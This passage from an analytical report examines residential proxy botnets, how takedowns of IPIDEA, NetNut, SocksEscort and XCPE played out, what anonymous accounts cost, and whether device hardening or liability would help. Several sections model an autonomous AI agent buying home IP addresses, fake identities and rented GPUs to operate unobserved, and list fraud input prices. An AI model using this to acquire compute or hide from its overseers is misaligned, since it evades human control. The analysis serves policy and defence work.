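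ProxyAM did much the same two years earlier. After Bitsight disrupted its Socks5Systemz botnet in December 2023, customers began leaving for competitors. According to Santos, ProxyAM rebranded in 2024 and started getting exit nodes from other proxy providers.

Large sellers also trade with one another even when they haven't been attacked. Lumen says most of them run their own botnets and resell other companies' devices, so a company with 500,000 devices can offer a service of five million. It found links between IPIDEA and at least four other large services in 2025 and 2026, including direct connections to many of Popa's control servers. The takedown left these links in place, which probably helped IPIDEA recover so fast. Lumen also describes a botnet that connects directly to IPIDEA, NetNut and a third service, and is run by a Chinese marketing company listed on the stock exchange there.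 If one of these networks lost its devices, it could turn to the others for more.

NetNut seems to have gained most from IPIDEA's troubles. Ben Brundage of Synthient told Krebs on Security (2026) that NetNut became significantly more popular after January and matched IPIDEA in daily traffic, size and price. Yet by Lumen's count, NetNut's own botnet, Popa, had shrunk. NetNut was probably buying capacity to serve its new customers, and there is some direct evidence for this. Nearly 75% of the G3Proxy devices that Lumen looked up in Spur's data appeared there as NetNut exit nodes.

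This trade also makes it harder to tell how far a network has recovered. IPIDEA's ten million addresses a day would be about half of Lumen's total for all the proxy botnets it tracks. If some of those addresses belong to partners, part of IPIDEA's growth reflects a change in who sells the connections rather than an increase in hijacked devices.

### SocksEscort, March 2026

SocksEscort was a much smaller network, and police led the action against it. Agencies in the United States and seven European countries, with help from Europol, Eurojust, Lumen and the Shadowserver Foundation, seized 34 domains and 23 servers. American officials froze $3.5 million in cryptocurrency. SocksEscort offered only about 8,000 infected routers in February, according to CyberScoop, more than a quarter of them in the United States. The 369,000 addresses reported in headlines were again a total for several years.

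The loss of 8,000 routers makes almost no difference to a market with millions of exit nodes. It may have mattered more to this service's customers, who could pick a specific address, as customers of small botnets usually can. A large pool of constantly changing television boxes is a poor substitute, even if a buyer filters it by city.

SocksEscort had already recovered from an earlier plunge in its number of proxies, which Spur's *Christmas in July* discusses. Lumen saw the botnet reach a new peak of more than 15,000 victims a day in January 2025. The 2026 operation went further by taking the servers and some of the money. No public count seems to show what has happened to the routers since. SocksEscort's operators built the botnet by exploiting a flaw in one manufacturer's home modems, and anyone else who knows of the flaw can use it on modems whose owners have not installed a fix.

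### NetNut, July 2026

On 2 July, the FBI and IRS criminal investigators seized hundreds of domains in an action against NetNut, with help from Google, Lumen and Shadowserver. Google disabled the Google accounts NetNut had used to control devices, and Play Protect disabled apps containing NetNut's SDKs. Google said the operator had lost millions of devices, as it had said of IPIDEA.

This time the network shut down almost completely. Layer3 Intel, a company that sells data on proxies, was sending about two million requests an hour through NetNut when the seizure began. Its *Measuring the NetNut takedown* (2026) reports that it normally saw around 1.2 million different addresses an hour. That number fell below half its normal level by the morning of 3 July and below 1% a day later. By 5 July it was down 99.92%. Layer3 Intel thinks suppliers disconnected one after another, because the decline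 was gradual and seizing one central server would have stopped everything at once.

NetNut's ownership may explain why it fell so much further than IPIDEA. Its parent, Alarum, was listed on Nasdaq and promised to cooperate with law enforcement. On 3 July, Alarum warned investors that prolonged disruption would probably cause material harm to its business, according to Wes (2026), in *[FORECAST] NetNut/Popa was a capacity disruption, not just a botnet takedown*. Its shares lost about 67% within a week. IPIDEA's operators had no public company to protect and rebuilt.

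Layer3 Intel then tried to measure how much of NetNut's supply had left the market. It had seen about 33 million addresses on NetNut in the 30 days before 4 July. Over the next 14 days, 51% of them appeared on at least one other proxy network. That figure means little on its own, because home addresses change and many of the rest would have disappeared anyway. So the company repeated the analysis using 4 June, when NetNut was still running, as an imaginary shutdown date, and compared addresses of the same age.

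| Last seen on NetNut | Seen on another network after 4 June | Seen on another network after 4 July |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 days before | 86.29% | 78.81% |
| 3–6 days before | 62.63% | 60.38% |
| 7–13 days before | 49.28% | 46.49% |
| 14–30 days before | 37.06% | 35.22% |

At the June rates, about 17.96 million of the addresses should have turned up elsewhere after the real shutdown, but only 16.90 million did. Layer3 Intel attributes the difference, about 1.06 million addresses, to the takedown. NetNut had used roughly 465,000 of these in its last two days.

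In June, while NetNut was still working normally, 86% of its most recent addresses appeared on a competing network within two weeks. Other companies were therefore already selling most of the supply before July, so it did not have to move to them then. Those companies can't all have been reselling NetNut, because their access would have ended when NetNut's did.

The estimate of 1.06 million is rough because Layer3 Intel compared only two months, and some of the smaller gaps in the table could be ordinary variation. It also tracked addresses rather than devices. If a household lost its NetNut box but still had an infected phone, its address would count as having reappeared, which would make the takedown look less effective than it was. Cassar, writing on the blog of the security vendor Peakhour, considers the comparison better than a simple before-and-after count but advises treating the result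 as an estimate.

Google's claim can still be true, because the two organisations were measuring different things. NetNut could have lost millions of devices even though most of them remained available through its competitors. Only the number still for sale matters to a fraudster or an AI agent looking for a home connection.

Layer3 Intel found that nearly 28% of the addresses were still reachable through Bright Data, which says that the people whose connections it uses have consented. Bright Data also argues that Google chooses its targets based on who scrapes its search results. The address data can't establish that claim. Cassar points out that shared addresses don't reveal what a supplier or provider knew. They also don't show that two companies were using the same device.

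### XCPE, November 2026

Google's most recent operation had a different kind of target, a manufacturer called Videostrong that loaded its television boxes with other companies' proxy SDKs. Disrupting it therefore affected several sellers at once. Google cut business ties with Videostrong and used legal action to take down the domains and servers that controlled the boxes. Krebs on Security lists Synthient among the partners and quotes Brundage calling it probably the largest operation yet against backdoored television boxes.

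One of the parties responsible for the takedown predicted that it would cut off at least ten million devices besides the 1.3 million XCPE boxes. Barely a month has passed, and nobody appears to have published an independent count. Videostrong's partners also have other ways of distributing their software, so they may be able to replace what they lost.

Still, going after a shared supplier makes it harder for sellers to replace lost devices by buying from each other. If only NetNut loses its devices, it can buy capacity from Jaguar, but there is less to buy if Jaguar loses boxes on the same day. The losses at Popa and Jaguar after the IPIDEA takedown suggest that this can happen, at least on a small scale. Jaguar will be worth watching because it gets most of its devices from boxes with preinstalled backdoors, and Google found Jaguar's software on XCPE devices. If Jaguar's numbers stay low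 well into 2027, that would be good evidence that the approach works.

### Why the devices can come back

When a takedown cuts off a control server, the proxy program on the home device keeps running and trying to reach its operators at the addresses it has stored. Investigators who seize a domain can intercept requests sent to it, but the operators can still give the device a new server address through any surviving route, such as the blockchain record that Kimwolf used.

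A device can also rejoin a proxy network through different software. Lumen often finds several infections on one device, and any of them may be able to install a new proxy program after the first stops working. Another operator can also install one through an open debugging port or an unpatched flaw. The owner probably wouldn't notice, because a streaming box would keep playing films.

Removing the software has a more lasting effect but is harder to do remotely. Play Protect can disable an app on a certified Android device, but the boxes used for Popa generally ran unofficial versions of Android that Play Protect doesn't cover, and XCPE's malware turned off Play Protect's app checks. On phones, a developer who lost income when one SDK was blocked could add a competitor's SDK in the next update. Investigators who take over a control server can't necessarily delete the malware, because Kimwolf's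 boxes would reject their commands and XCPE's boxes restore the backdoor after a restart.

After a takedown, operators and defenders therefore race to reach the same devices. The operators know the software and have probably prepared backup servers, while the defenders must persuade owners to replace equipment that seems to work.

### Do repeated takedowns shrink the pool?

A lot of evidence supports the view that takedowns only move customers around. 911's customers got access to a larger network within months, NetNut grew when IPIDEA was in trouble, and most of NetNut's recent addresses stayed on sale after it closed. IPinfo found that 46% of the residential proxy addresses it tracked were in more than one provider's pool. IPinfo's *Why 79 Million Proxy IPs Don't Disappear After a Takedown* puts the overlap between providers at 74% to 88%.

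The number of vulnerable devices also grows every year as manufacturers stop updating products people still use, according to Ryan English of Lumen, who told CyberScoop that the total is more than a billion. Google, HUMAN and others reduced the scale of Badbox and its successor between 2023 and 2025, according to Santos. Even so, the same malware families were supplying IPIDEA in January 2026.

The opposing view is that a provider hit by a takedown can buy from competitors only while they have something to sell. Google now says it must target the infrastructure of several connected providers to have a lasting effect. Lumen agrees that taking down one provider alone is likely to bring only short-lived results. Both companies are arguing for doing takedowns differently, not conceding that takedowns cannot work, and both would be carrying them out.

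The 2026 actions are a weak test of that idea because the two largest sellers, IPIDEA and NetNut, lost their servers more than five months apart. By the time the FBI seized NetNut's domains, IPIDEA had finished moving to new servers and was about to pass its original size. If the authorities had acted against both in the same week, along with Jaguar, Kookeey and G3Proxy, customers would have had far fewer alternatives. It is unclear whether they could, because many of these companies operate from China, and about half of the malicious proxy botnets that Lumen tracks are Chinese-run.

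Prices would help to settle the argument. If takedowns made home connections scarce, a gigabyte of proxy traffic should cost more afterwards. The public evidence is little more than Spur's remark that 911's replacement charged about the same and Brundage's that NetNut's price matched IPIDEA's. There seems to be no published price series covering the months before and after any of these actions. Sellers could also be absorbing higher wholesale costs without raising their customers' prices.

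For now the first view fits the evidence better. Where takedowns were measured independently, they removed perhaps a million addresses from NetNut and a quarter of IPIDEA's devices for a few months. Layer3 Intel counts more than 70 million residential proxy addresses live at any given time, so its estimate for NetNut is about 1.5% of the supply. Several large takedowns close together might remove much more, but nobody has tried that yet.

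Takedowns do hurt the people who run and use these services. Wang lost his freedom and tens of millions of dollars in assets, and Alarum's shareholders lost most of their investment in a week. When 911 closed, customers lost access to the money in their accounts and had to find another seller. A customer who already has accounts with two unconnected networks can avoid most of that inconvenience.

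## What does an anonymous account cost, and how much of that is the address?

An anonymous account can cost anywhere from less than a dollar to several hundred dollars, depending on what the service requires from new customers. The home IP address costs roughly 20 cents either way. That is nearly half the cost of an account that needs only an email address and a phone number, but a negligible part for someone who also needs a payment card and identity documents, or who plans to spend thousands of dollars on computing.

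### What residential proxy traffic costs

Residential traffic once sold for $15 a gigabyte, according to Proxyway's *Proxy Market Research 2025* (2025). The median price for a 5 GB purchase fell by 53% in a year, to $4 a gigabyte in early 2025. Larger purchases were already cheaper per gigabyte, and their prices fell less, by 36% at 50 GB and 26% at 500 GB. Proxyway earns affiliate income from the industry it reviews, but these are list prices, which anyone can check.

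The fall has since slowed. Proxyway's *Proxy Market Research 2026* covers 13 sellers and relies mostly on data from March and April. It puts the median price at $3.75 a gigabyte for 5 GB, $3.00 for 50 GB and $2.25 for 500 GB. Over a year, the 5 GB price rose by 70% at IPRoyal and 50% at Oxylabs, after both ended long-running discounts, and fell by about 42% at Webshare. The increases came after Google's action against IPIDEA in January, but annual figures can't show whether it caused them. Most of the sellers who answered Proxyway's questionnaire expected prices to stabilise, because they have to pay for home connections and servers.

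List prices at the two largest sellers were still in a similar range in October 2026. Oxylabs' *Buy Fast Residential Proxies* advertises traffic from $4 a gigabyte. Bright Data's *Residential Proxies Pricing* lists $8 a gigabyte without a commitment and $5 on a plan costing $1,999 a month. A coupon halves Bright Data's prices for three months.

Sellers that draw on botnets charge far less. Proxyway found that they often charge under $0.50 per gigabyte and sometimes only $0.15, and that some Chinese sellers offer unlimited traffic for a fixed fee. A customer who doesn't care how the seller got its devices can therefore pay less than a seventh of the median price.

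### What buyers pay extra for

The cheapest addresses may be ones that websites already distrust. DataImpulse, a low-cost seller, charges $1 a gigabyte for its ordinary pool and $5 for one filtered for quality. Evomi's basic service costs 49 cents a gigabyte, but location options and filters, including one for suspected fraud, can multiply the price by up to 15, to $7.35, which is more than most of its competitors charge.

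Proxyway also checked 20,000 addresses from each seller against IPinfo's database of known residential proxies. The database flagged 17% of IPRoyal's addresses and 28% of Oxylabs', the two most expensive services at 5 GB. It flagged about half of those from DataImpulse's ordinary pool and from Proxyrack, another cheap seller. NetNut had the highest share, 56%, despite charging a fairly typical price, so paying more does not guarantee an address that is less likely to be flagged. Proxyway does not fully trust such databases, and a website may use a different one or none.

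All 13 sellers let customers choose a city or keep the same address for a while, usually at no extra charge, though DataImpulse doubles its price for location filters. Someone who needs to return to an account from the same address for weeks might do better with an ISP proxy, which Bright Data rents from $1.30 per address.

Some features are available only to buyers who identify themselves, and a buyer trying to stay anonymous would probably rather pay more. After the Kimwolf botnet spread through proxy networks, some sellers began requiring identity checks for customers who wanted to choose a particular internet provider's network, and others withdrew the option. Oxylabs may also require a check before it lets a customer select addresses by the device's operating system.

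### What else a new customer needs

Email accounts cost almost nothing, and so do answers to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep automated visitors out. *Identity Amortization* (2026), a paper on the economics of fake accounts, uses prices from an older study of Google accounts by Thomas and colleagues, who found email accounts on sale for $5 per thousand and people who would solve CAPTCHAs for $0.70 per thousand. Together that comes to 0.57 cents per account. Prices have probably changed since, but they would have to rise enormously to make much difference.

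Phone numbers cost more, and the data on them is much better. Many platforms text a code to a new customer's phone, and vendors sell the use of numbers that can receive it. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index that tracks what these vendors charge. The study behind the index, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

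In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.26 in the United States, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. Prices also vary by platform. The global average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from.

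These prices don't guarantee a working account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with numbers from one large vendor and over 90% of the time with numbers from another. They attribute much of the difference to the type of number. Platforms have learned to recognise cheap virtual numbers, while a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. If buyers had to pay for failed attempts, they would pay for nearly five numbers per account at the 21% rate. Some platforms also ban the IP address after a failure, so a buyer who chooses cheap numbers may need more addresses.

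A service may also look for signs of an established device. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (2020) studied a criminal market for user profiles, including browser cookies, that malware had stolen from people's computers. The median price of a profile ranged from $6.96 in Finland to $9.55 in Spain, and prices appeared to have doubled since November 2019. These prices are only a rough guide to the cost of making a new customer's device look ordinary, because criminals buy the profiles mainly to get into victims' existing accounts, and someone with a normal laptop already has a plausible device.

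Payment and identity are the expensive parts of an anonymous account. *SoK: The Ghost Trilemma* (2023) estimates the cost of creating fake users under different kinds of verification. It puts a fake credit card at $25 to $300 and a fake identity document at about $200. Renting a business address through a shell company costs $1,494 to $14,800 a year per supposed employee. The paper collected these figures from other sources, and they are now at least three years old.

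The price of a document may have fallen since then. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) describes sellers who offer cheap AI-generated images of identity documents, and cites media reports that some of these images passed checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and payment companies. Experts can still tell them from genuine documents on close examination, so the cost to a buyer depends on how carefully the service checks.

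Customers can also spread some of these costs over several accounts. In the data that *Identity Amortization* uses, 58% of abusive accounts belonged to groups of at least five that shared a phone number. If five accounts shared a $300 identity and the service did not notice the connection, the identity would cost $60 per account.

### The cost of one sign-up

Suppose that opening an account uses 50 megabytes (0.05 GB), enough to load several pages full of images and scripts. At $4 a gigabyte, the traffic costs $0.20. The table adds this to the prices above for services that require progressively more from a new user. The last column shows how much the total would rise if proxy traffic cost $40 a gigabyte.

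| What the service requires | Cost without traffic | Traffic's share of the total | Rise in total at $40 a gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, CAPTCHA and American phone number | $0.27 | 43% | 387% |
| The same, plus a stolen browser profile at $7.21 (the German median) | $7.48 | 2.6% | 23% |
| Email, CAPTCHA and phone number, plus a fake card at $25 | $25.27 | 0.8% | 7% |
| Email, CAPTCHA and phone number, plus a fake card at $100 and identity document at $200 | $300.27 | 0.07% | 0.6% |

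If traffic cost ten times as much, the simplest account would cost almost five times as much, but the most heavily checked one would cost less than 1% more. The result for the simplest account depends most on the assumptions. Someone opening thousands of accounts would probably block images and could use a much cheaper seller. At $0.50 a gigabyte, traffic would be about 9% of the simplest account's cost. The table also combines prices from different years, but probably none is wrong enough to make traffic important in the last row.

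A customer who wants only one account can't buy just 20 cents' worth of traffic. The cheapest plans in Proxyway's survey had a median price of $4, and Oxylabs' plans started at $30. For this customer, the minimum purchase matters more than the price per gigabyte. One gigabyte is enough for 20 sign-ups at the assumed size, so a bulk buyer can ignore the minimum.

Because an address costs so little, the buyer also has good reason to pay for a better one. Suppose a service refuses 30% of applications from an ordinary proxy and 25% from a cleaner one, and each refusal wastes a card and document worth $300. The average cost of a successful application would fall from about $429 to $400. That $29 saving would justify paying more than $400 a gigabyte for the cleaner addresses. These refusal rates are invented, and companies don't publish the real ones, but even a small improvement in acceptance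 can be worth far more than the traffic costs.

### The cost of a month's computing

To run a large AI model itself, an agent needs GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation. Sellers often rent them out in servers of eight. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) puts the price of an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, at between $2 and $12 an hour and cites a market median of about $3.39. At the median, eight H100s cost $19,526 for 30 days (720 hours). Ten gigabytes of proxy traffic at $4 per gigabyte cost $40, or 0.2% of the combined bill.

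The proxy's share of the total stays tiny at other GPU prices. Amazon lists eight H100s at $47.757 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which updated its figures in October 2026. That is $34,385 a month, which reduces the proxy's share to 0.12%. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives a one-year contract price of $2.35 per GPU per hour in March 2026. Eight GPUs would then cost $13,536 a month, and proxy traffic would be 0.3% of the total.

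GPU contract prices had been $1.70 in October 2025. The increase added $3,744 a month to the cost of eight GPUs, more than ninety times the proxy bill. If that increase did not stop people from renting GPUs, a more expensive proxy won't either. Ten gigabytes of proxy traffic would cost a tenth of the median GPU bill only if the price rose nearly fifty-fold, to about $195 a gigabyte.

Ten gigabytes is also more than the customer is likely to need. The customer needs the home address to open the account and perhaps to log in and manage it, but the rented server sends and receives its own data directly. If the agent did send a copy of a model through the proxy, the 27-billion-parameter one described earlier would be about 13.5 GB and add $54.

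The $300 for a card and document would be only about 1.5% of the GPU bill. An agent that can pay for a month of computing can afford a false identity, but the identity still has to pass the check. The agent may also struggle to find GPUs to rent. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type.

### Password guessing and scraping

The calculation is different for a customer who mainly buys traffic, such as an attacker trying stolen passwords on other people's accounts. Suppose each login attempt uses 20 kilobytes. A million attempts would then use 20 GB, which costs about $60 at $3 a gigabyte. The attacker reuses the same software and password list each time, so traffic could easily be the largest cost of another million attempts. Most attempts fail, so the proceeds from the few that succeed have to cover the cost of them all.

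The same attack would cost $3 to $10 through the cheapest botnet-based sellers. If their prices rose tenfold, it would still cost only $30 to $100. That could end attacks on accounts worth very little, such as streaming accounts, but an attacker who expects to find a few bank accounts could easily pay it.

Scraping also uses a lot of data. A thousand web pages of 200 kilobytes each total 0.2 GB, which costs $0.39 at $1.94 a gigabyte, the average price Proxyway found for purchases of 1,000 GB. Bright Data charges from $1 per thousand requests for a service that also deals with websites' attempts to block the scraper. Traffic could therefore account for around two-fifths of that price, or much more if the pages contain video.

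Scrapers can switch to a cheaper product more easily than fraudsters can. At 50 GB, shared data-centre proxies cost a median of $0.54 a gigabyte. In Proxyway's tests, they opened popular websites 57% of the time, compared with 74% for residential proxies, which were tested on a slightly different set of sites. Even if every failure used as much data as a success, the customer would pay $0.94 per useful gigabyte through data-centre proxies and $4.03 through residential ones. Data-centre proxies are therefore better value for scraping sites that tolerate them, though no number of attempts will help with a site that blocks all data-centre traffic.

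Some evidence suggests that customers respond to price. As residential traffic became cheaper, data-centre proxies fell from 85% of the seller Rayobyte's revenue in 2023 to 42.4% in 2025. Better blocking also pushed customers towards home addresses, so price explains only part of the change. Some sellers now help customers save money. Byteful, for example, offers an option to send some of a browser's requests through data-centre addresses to reduce residential traffic.

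### Whom would a price rise affect?

A price rise would first affect companies that collect web data. They buy enormous quantities, and sellers depend heavily on a few of them. Proxyway reports that six customers provided half of NetNut's $40 million revenue in 2025, and that at least one used the service to train language models. Such companies could pay more, collect less, move some work to data centres or buy data others have already collected. Most are lawful businesses, so a general price rise would fall heavily on buyers whom nobody was trying to stop.

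Among criminals, higher proxy prices would mainly affect those who make little money from each connection. A fraudulent publisher has to load a page and its advertisements for every fake view, so more expensive traffic reduces the profit. Higher prices would also affect people who open social media accounts in bulk or try millions of passwords on low-value accounts. However, many of these customers probably buy from the cheapest sellers, and they might pay no more than before if only the large, more careful companies raised their prices.

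The price of proxy traffic matters little to someone who has already stolen a bank customer's password, because they need only a few megabytes to log in from the right city and may hope to take thousands of dollars. It also matters little to government hackers. The Russian group that broke into Microsoft deliberately made few password attempts, and the information it wanted was worth far more than the connections.

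Organisations that open many accounts to use something valuable would also hardly notice a rise in proxy prices. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It is not known whether those accounts used home connections, but if they all had, signing up at 0.05 GB each would have taken 1,200 GB. At $1.94 a gigabyte, that costs around $2,300, or about 10 cents per account. If the price rose tenfold, it would still be under a dollar per account.

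How much higher proxy prices would hinder an autonomous agent depends on what it wants to rent. If an agent can pay for eight GPUs, paying ten times as much for its proxy would raise its monthly costs by less than 2%. For an agent that has only $50 and wants a small server and access to somebody else's model, even a $30 minimum proxy purchase would be a serious obstacle. It could use a cheaper seller or do without a residential IP address, and the obstacle would disappear once it started earning money.

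A shortage of connections could affect agents and criminals more than these prices suggest. When 911 S5 closed in 2022, SocksEscort turned new customers away because it did not have enough connections to sell. A buyer who is turned away can't get a connection by paying another 20 cents, and may have to use an address that is more likely to fail a check. Even so, a buyer would need only a few usable home connections to open the account that rents the GPUs, and their price would hardly matter.

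## How much would hardening home equipment raise the cost?

Better security on home devices would probably raise the price of a residential proxy by only a few per cent, because it stops break-ins, but most exit nodes seem to join in other ways. Rules that also kept proxy code out of apps and firmware might nearly double the price. That increase would hurt someone who guesses passwords in bulk, but it would add less than 1% to the costs of someone who rents GPUs. These estimates come from a simple model, and some of its inputs are guesses because nobody has measured them.

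### Which measures close which routes?

Narrow hardening uses updates, unique passwords and closed ports to make a device harder to break into. It works well against attackers who have to break in. Water Barghest's scripts only worked on devices with unfixed flaws, and Kimwolf spread mostly through a debugging port that required no password. If manufacturers had fixed the flaws and closed the port, both botnets would have been much smaller.

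Hardening home equipment does not stop software that the user or the manufacturer has allowed onto the device. A television with the latest updates will still relay strangers' traffic if its owner installs a game containing a proxy SDK. If the manufacturer sells access to its customers' connections, an update can deliver the proxy code.

A strong password would not have stopped the backdoor behind Badbox 2.0 from reaching devices. According to a summary by CGU (2025), a Californian university, some devices shipped with the backdoor in their firmware, and some downloaded it from a control server when they first started up. Others got it from an app the user had installed from an unofficial store.

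Broad hardening adds rules that keep proxy code out of firmware and apps. Each kind of rule has gaps of its own.

| Measure | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Updates, unique passwords and closed ports | Break-ins | SDKs, factory code and volunteers |
| A ban on proxy SDKs in an app store | SDKs in that store's apps, including some that users agreed to | Apps from elsewhere and factory code |
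| Device certification | Factory code that the tests detect | Uncertified devices and code that hides from the tests |
| Import rules | New models of the kinds they cover | Devices already in homes |

### App-store bans

An app store can keep proxy code out of many homes with one decision. LG made such a decision in July 2026, after Spur searched the files of 6,038 LG and Samsung television apps for traces of known proxy SDKs. *Nearly Half of LG Smart TV Apps Are Laced with Proxies* (Sutter, 2026) reports that 2,058 of the apps contained a proxy SDK. The rate was 42.5% for LG and 26.9% for Samsung, according to Help Net Security's *Residential proxy SDKs are hiding in LG and Samsung smart TV apps*.

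These are shares of apps, not televisions. Proxy companies appear to have published some of the apps themselves, including 367 under Bright Data's various names and 16 under Honeygain's. Sutter thinks that many of these simple games, clocks and screensavers exist mainly to run the SDK. If few people install them, far fewer than 42.5% of LG televisions are exit nodes.

At least some of the apps ask for consent. In Sutter's examples, the app asks once, and the proxy can keep running after the user closes it. A Pac-Man game for Samsung televisions offers a choice between watching advertisements and letting Bright Data use the connection. Anyone with the remote control, including a child, can accept.

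LG told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that it would suspend any app whose developer did not remove the proxy option. The policy applies whether or not the user agreed to the proxy, so it should also cut off some volunteers. Bright Data responded that every participant opts in on a dedicated screen, that it vets every customer and that the accounting firm PwC has audited its practices a second time. Suspending an app stops new downloads, but the app may stay on televisions that already have it, and LG didn't mention those. No recount seems to have been published since July.

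Amazon already prohibits apps that provide proxy services to third parties, and Roku reportedly blocks them too. VPNCentral's *Free Smart TV Apps Turn Devices Into Residential Proxies for AI Scraping* cites a report in The Verge that Bright Data stopped supporting Roku, Android TV and Amazon's Fire TV after policy changes, but still listed Samsung and LG. So the earlier bans had an effect, but they may also have pushed developers towards the platforms that still allowed proxies, since it isn't hard to publish the same app in another store. A ban by Samsung would close the most obvious remaining gap on televisions, though proxy operators could still use phones, computers and unofficial boxes.

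An app store also needs a way to find proxy code. Clark and colleagues trained software on 3,781 Android apps from eight proxy networks to recognise the structure of proxy code, then ran it on 4,887 apps from Google Play. When they set it to catch 95% of known proxy apps, it also flagged 5.2% of the Play apps, or about 250. At that rate, a store with a million apps would have around 52,000 to check by other means.

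Developers can also disguise the code by renaming parts of it. This changed 70% of one model's answers, although a version that ignored names resisted the trick and was only slightly less accurate. Unfamiliar SDKs were a bigger problem. When Clark and colleagues left one provider out of the training data and allowed only 1% false alarms, the detector caught between 0.5% and 53% of that provider's apps, depending on the provider. App review should therefore be good at removing today's SDKs but much less reliable against their replacements. It would still raise SDK companies' costs, because they would have to keep rewriting their code and finding developers willing to risk losing their place in the store.

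### Device certification

Certification is supposed to catch malicious code installed at the factory before anyone buys the device, but some of Videostrong's infected boxes passed Google's tests. Google has responded by improving the tests and penalizing the company. Rijo (2026), in *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes*, reports that Google has banned Videostrong and any future subsidiaries or affiliates from making certified Android devices or supplying software to other certified manufacturers.

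This gives manufacturers of certified devices something to lose, but it has little effect on those that sell cheap unofficial boxes online, because anyone can build a device on the open-source version of Android without Google's approval. The Badbox 2.0 devices with preinstalled backdoors were built this way.

Testing before sale also can't detect code that arrives six months later. Google says it is improving how it verifies the firmware of certified Android TV devices, but outsiders can't yet judge how well that works.

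### What do current laws require?

British and European device laws deal mainly with break-ins, while the new American router rule depends on the country of manufacture.

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act covers consumer devices that can connect to the internet or a home network. Its detailed requirements are in the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023), which took effect on 29 April 2024. Passwords must be unique to each device or set by the user. The manufacturer must explain how to report security flaws and publish an end date for security updates. It can choose a short support period but can't shorten it after publishing it.

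A box with a backdoor could meet all of these requirements, and none of them forbids a proxy SDK. The password rule might not even have covered the open debugging port that Kimwolf used, because the port had no password.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers, from 11 December 2027, to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must also provide security updates, generally for at least five years. Manufacturers would find it hard to justify leaving a debugging port open under these rules.

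The act works less well against dishonest manufacturers. A secret backdoor would presumably breach the act's general duty to provide an appropriate level of security, so authorities could order the product off the market. But manufacturers can assess most ordinary products themselves, and one that deliberately planted a backdoor won't report it. The act also requires products to offer a reset to their original state, according to the text in Prighter's *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*. A reset can remove malware added later, but the original state of an XCPE box includes the backdoor. Apps that relay traffic with the user's agreement are a separate matter because they aren't clearly a vulnerability.

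In the United States, importers and retailers can't sell most new electronic devices without authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). On 23 March 2026, the FCC (2026) added all foreign-made consumer routers to its Covered List, which blocks authorization of new models. Shops can still sell models the FCC had already authorized, and people can keep the routers they own. The Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security can exempt a product by granting it "conditional approval".

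The exemptions matter a great deal because no consumer Wi-Fi router is wholly American-made (Hively, 2026, *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made*). Applicants for an exemption must disclose their supply chains and ownership. ASUS may keep introducing foreign-made routers until 6 March 2028, and Netgear received a similar approval earlier, but TP-Link still had none in September (Oberoi, 2026, *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers*). Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers* reports that those two companies have since received approvals for specific products.

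A router's country of manufacture is a poor guide to how easily someone can break into it. The Department of Justice said most of the routers in Volt Typhoon's KV Botnet were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received updates. The import rule does nothing about old routers like these.

The FCC's ban on new foreign-made consumer routers could even have made routers less secure. FCC rules normally forbid changes to equipment on the Covered List, including software updates, as Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers Made Outside the United States* explains. The FCC therefore issued a waiver that lets already authorized routers receive security fixes. The waiver was due to end on 1 March 2027, but in May the FCC extended it to 1 January 2029, citing the dangers of unsupported equipment, according to CE Pro's *FCC Extends Software Update Cutoff on Foreign-Made Routers Until 2029*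 (2026). If the waiver lapses, many American households could own routers that manufacturers are not allowed to fix.

The router rule does not cover television streaming boxes, which seem to supply far more exit nodes than routers do. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that the FCC has begun to list whole categories of product instead of individual companies. The FCC could add streaming boxes the same way, but only if a national security authority directed it to.

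The US Cyber Trust Mark, which the FCC adopted in 2024, is a voluntary label showing that a product meets certain security standards. A company selling infected boxes has no reason to apply for it, and people looking for the cheapest box may not care about it.

### Should owners be liable?

Legal liability could give owners a stronger reason to secure their equipment. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a version of this in *d/acc* (2025), an essay on developing technology that favours defence over attack. He considers what rules he would support if the risk from AI were high and very powerful systems might be five years away. He starts with liability because it is general, while rules aimed at particular models can quickly go out of date. He thinks this happened with a Californian bill that relied on the cost of training.

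Buterin likes the idea of making an AI system's users liable, because they decide how to use it. That would encourage companies to build tools that closely follow a person's intentions. But some users are anonymous or could never pay for a catastrophe, so he also sees a case for holding AI developers and companies that offer AI as a service liable. He suggests extending liability to the owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking, while carrying out a catastrophically harmful action. He argues that this would create a broad incentive to secure the world's infrastructure, especially in computing and biology.

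The idea makes sense for a cloud company or a laboratory, which can hire security staff and buy insurance. Buterin presents it as a way to reach parties that are more certain to have money. A family with a cheap television box usually doesn't have much, and the threat of liability for a very rare catastrophe may not affect which box it buys.

Owners of pre-infected boxes also can't take the precautions that would avoid liability, because XCPE is hard to detect and returns after being uninstalled. *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* found that Google had published no removal steps for existing boxes by 8 November. Holding these owners liable would punish them for bad luck without making the boxes safer. They could avoid the risk by not having a box, but that is a lot to ask of someone who bought a certified one in good faith.

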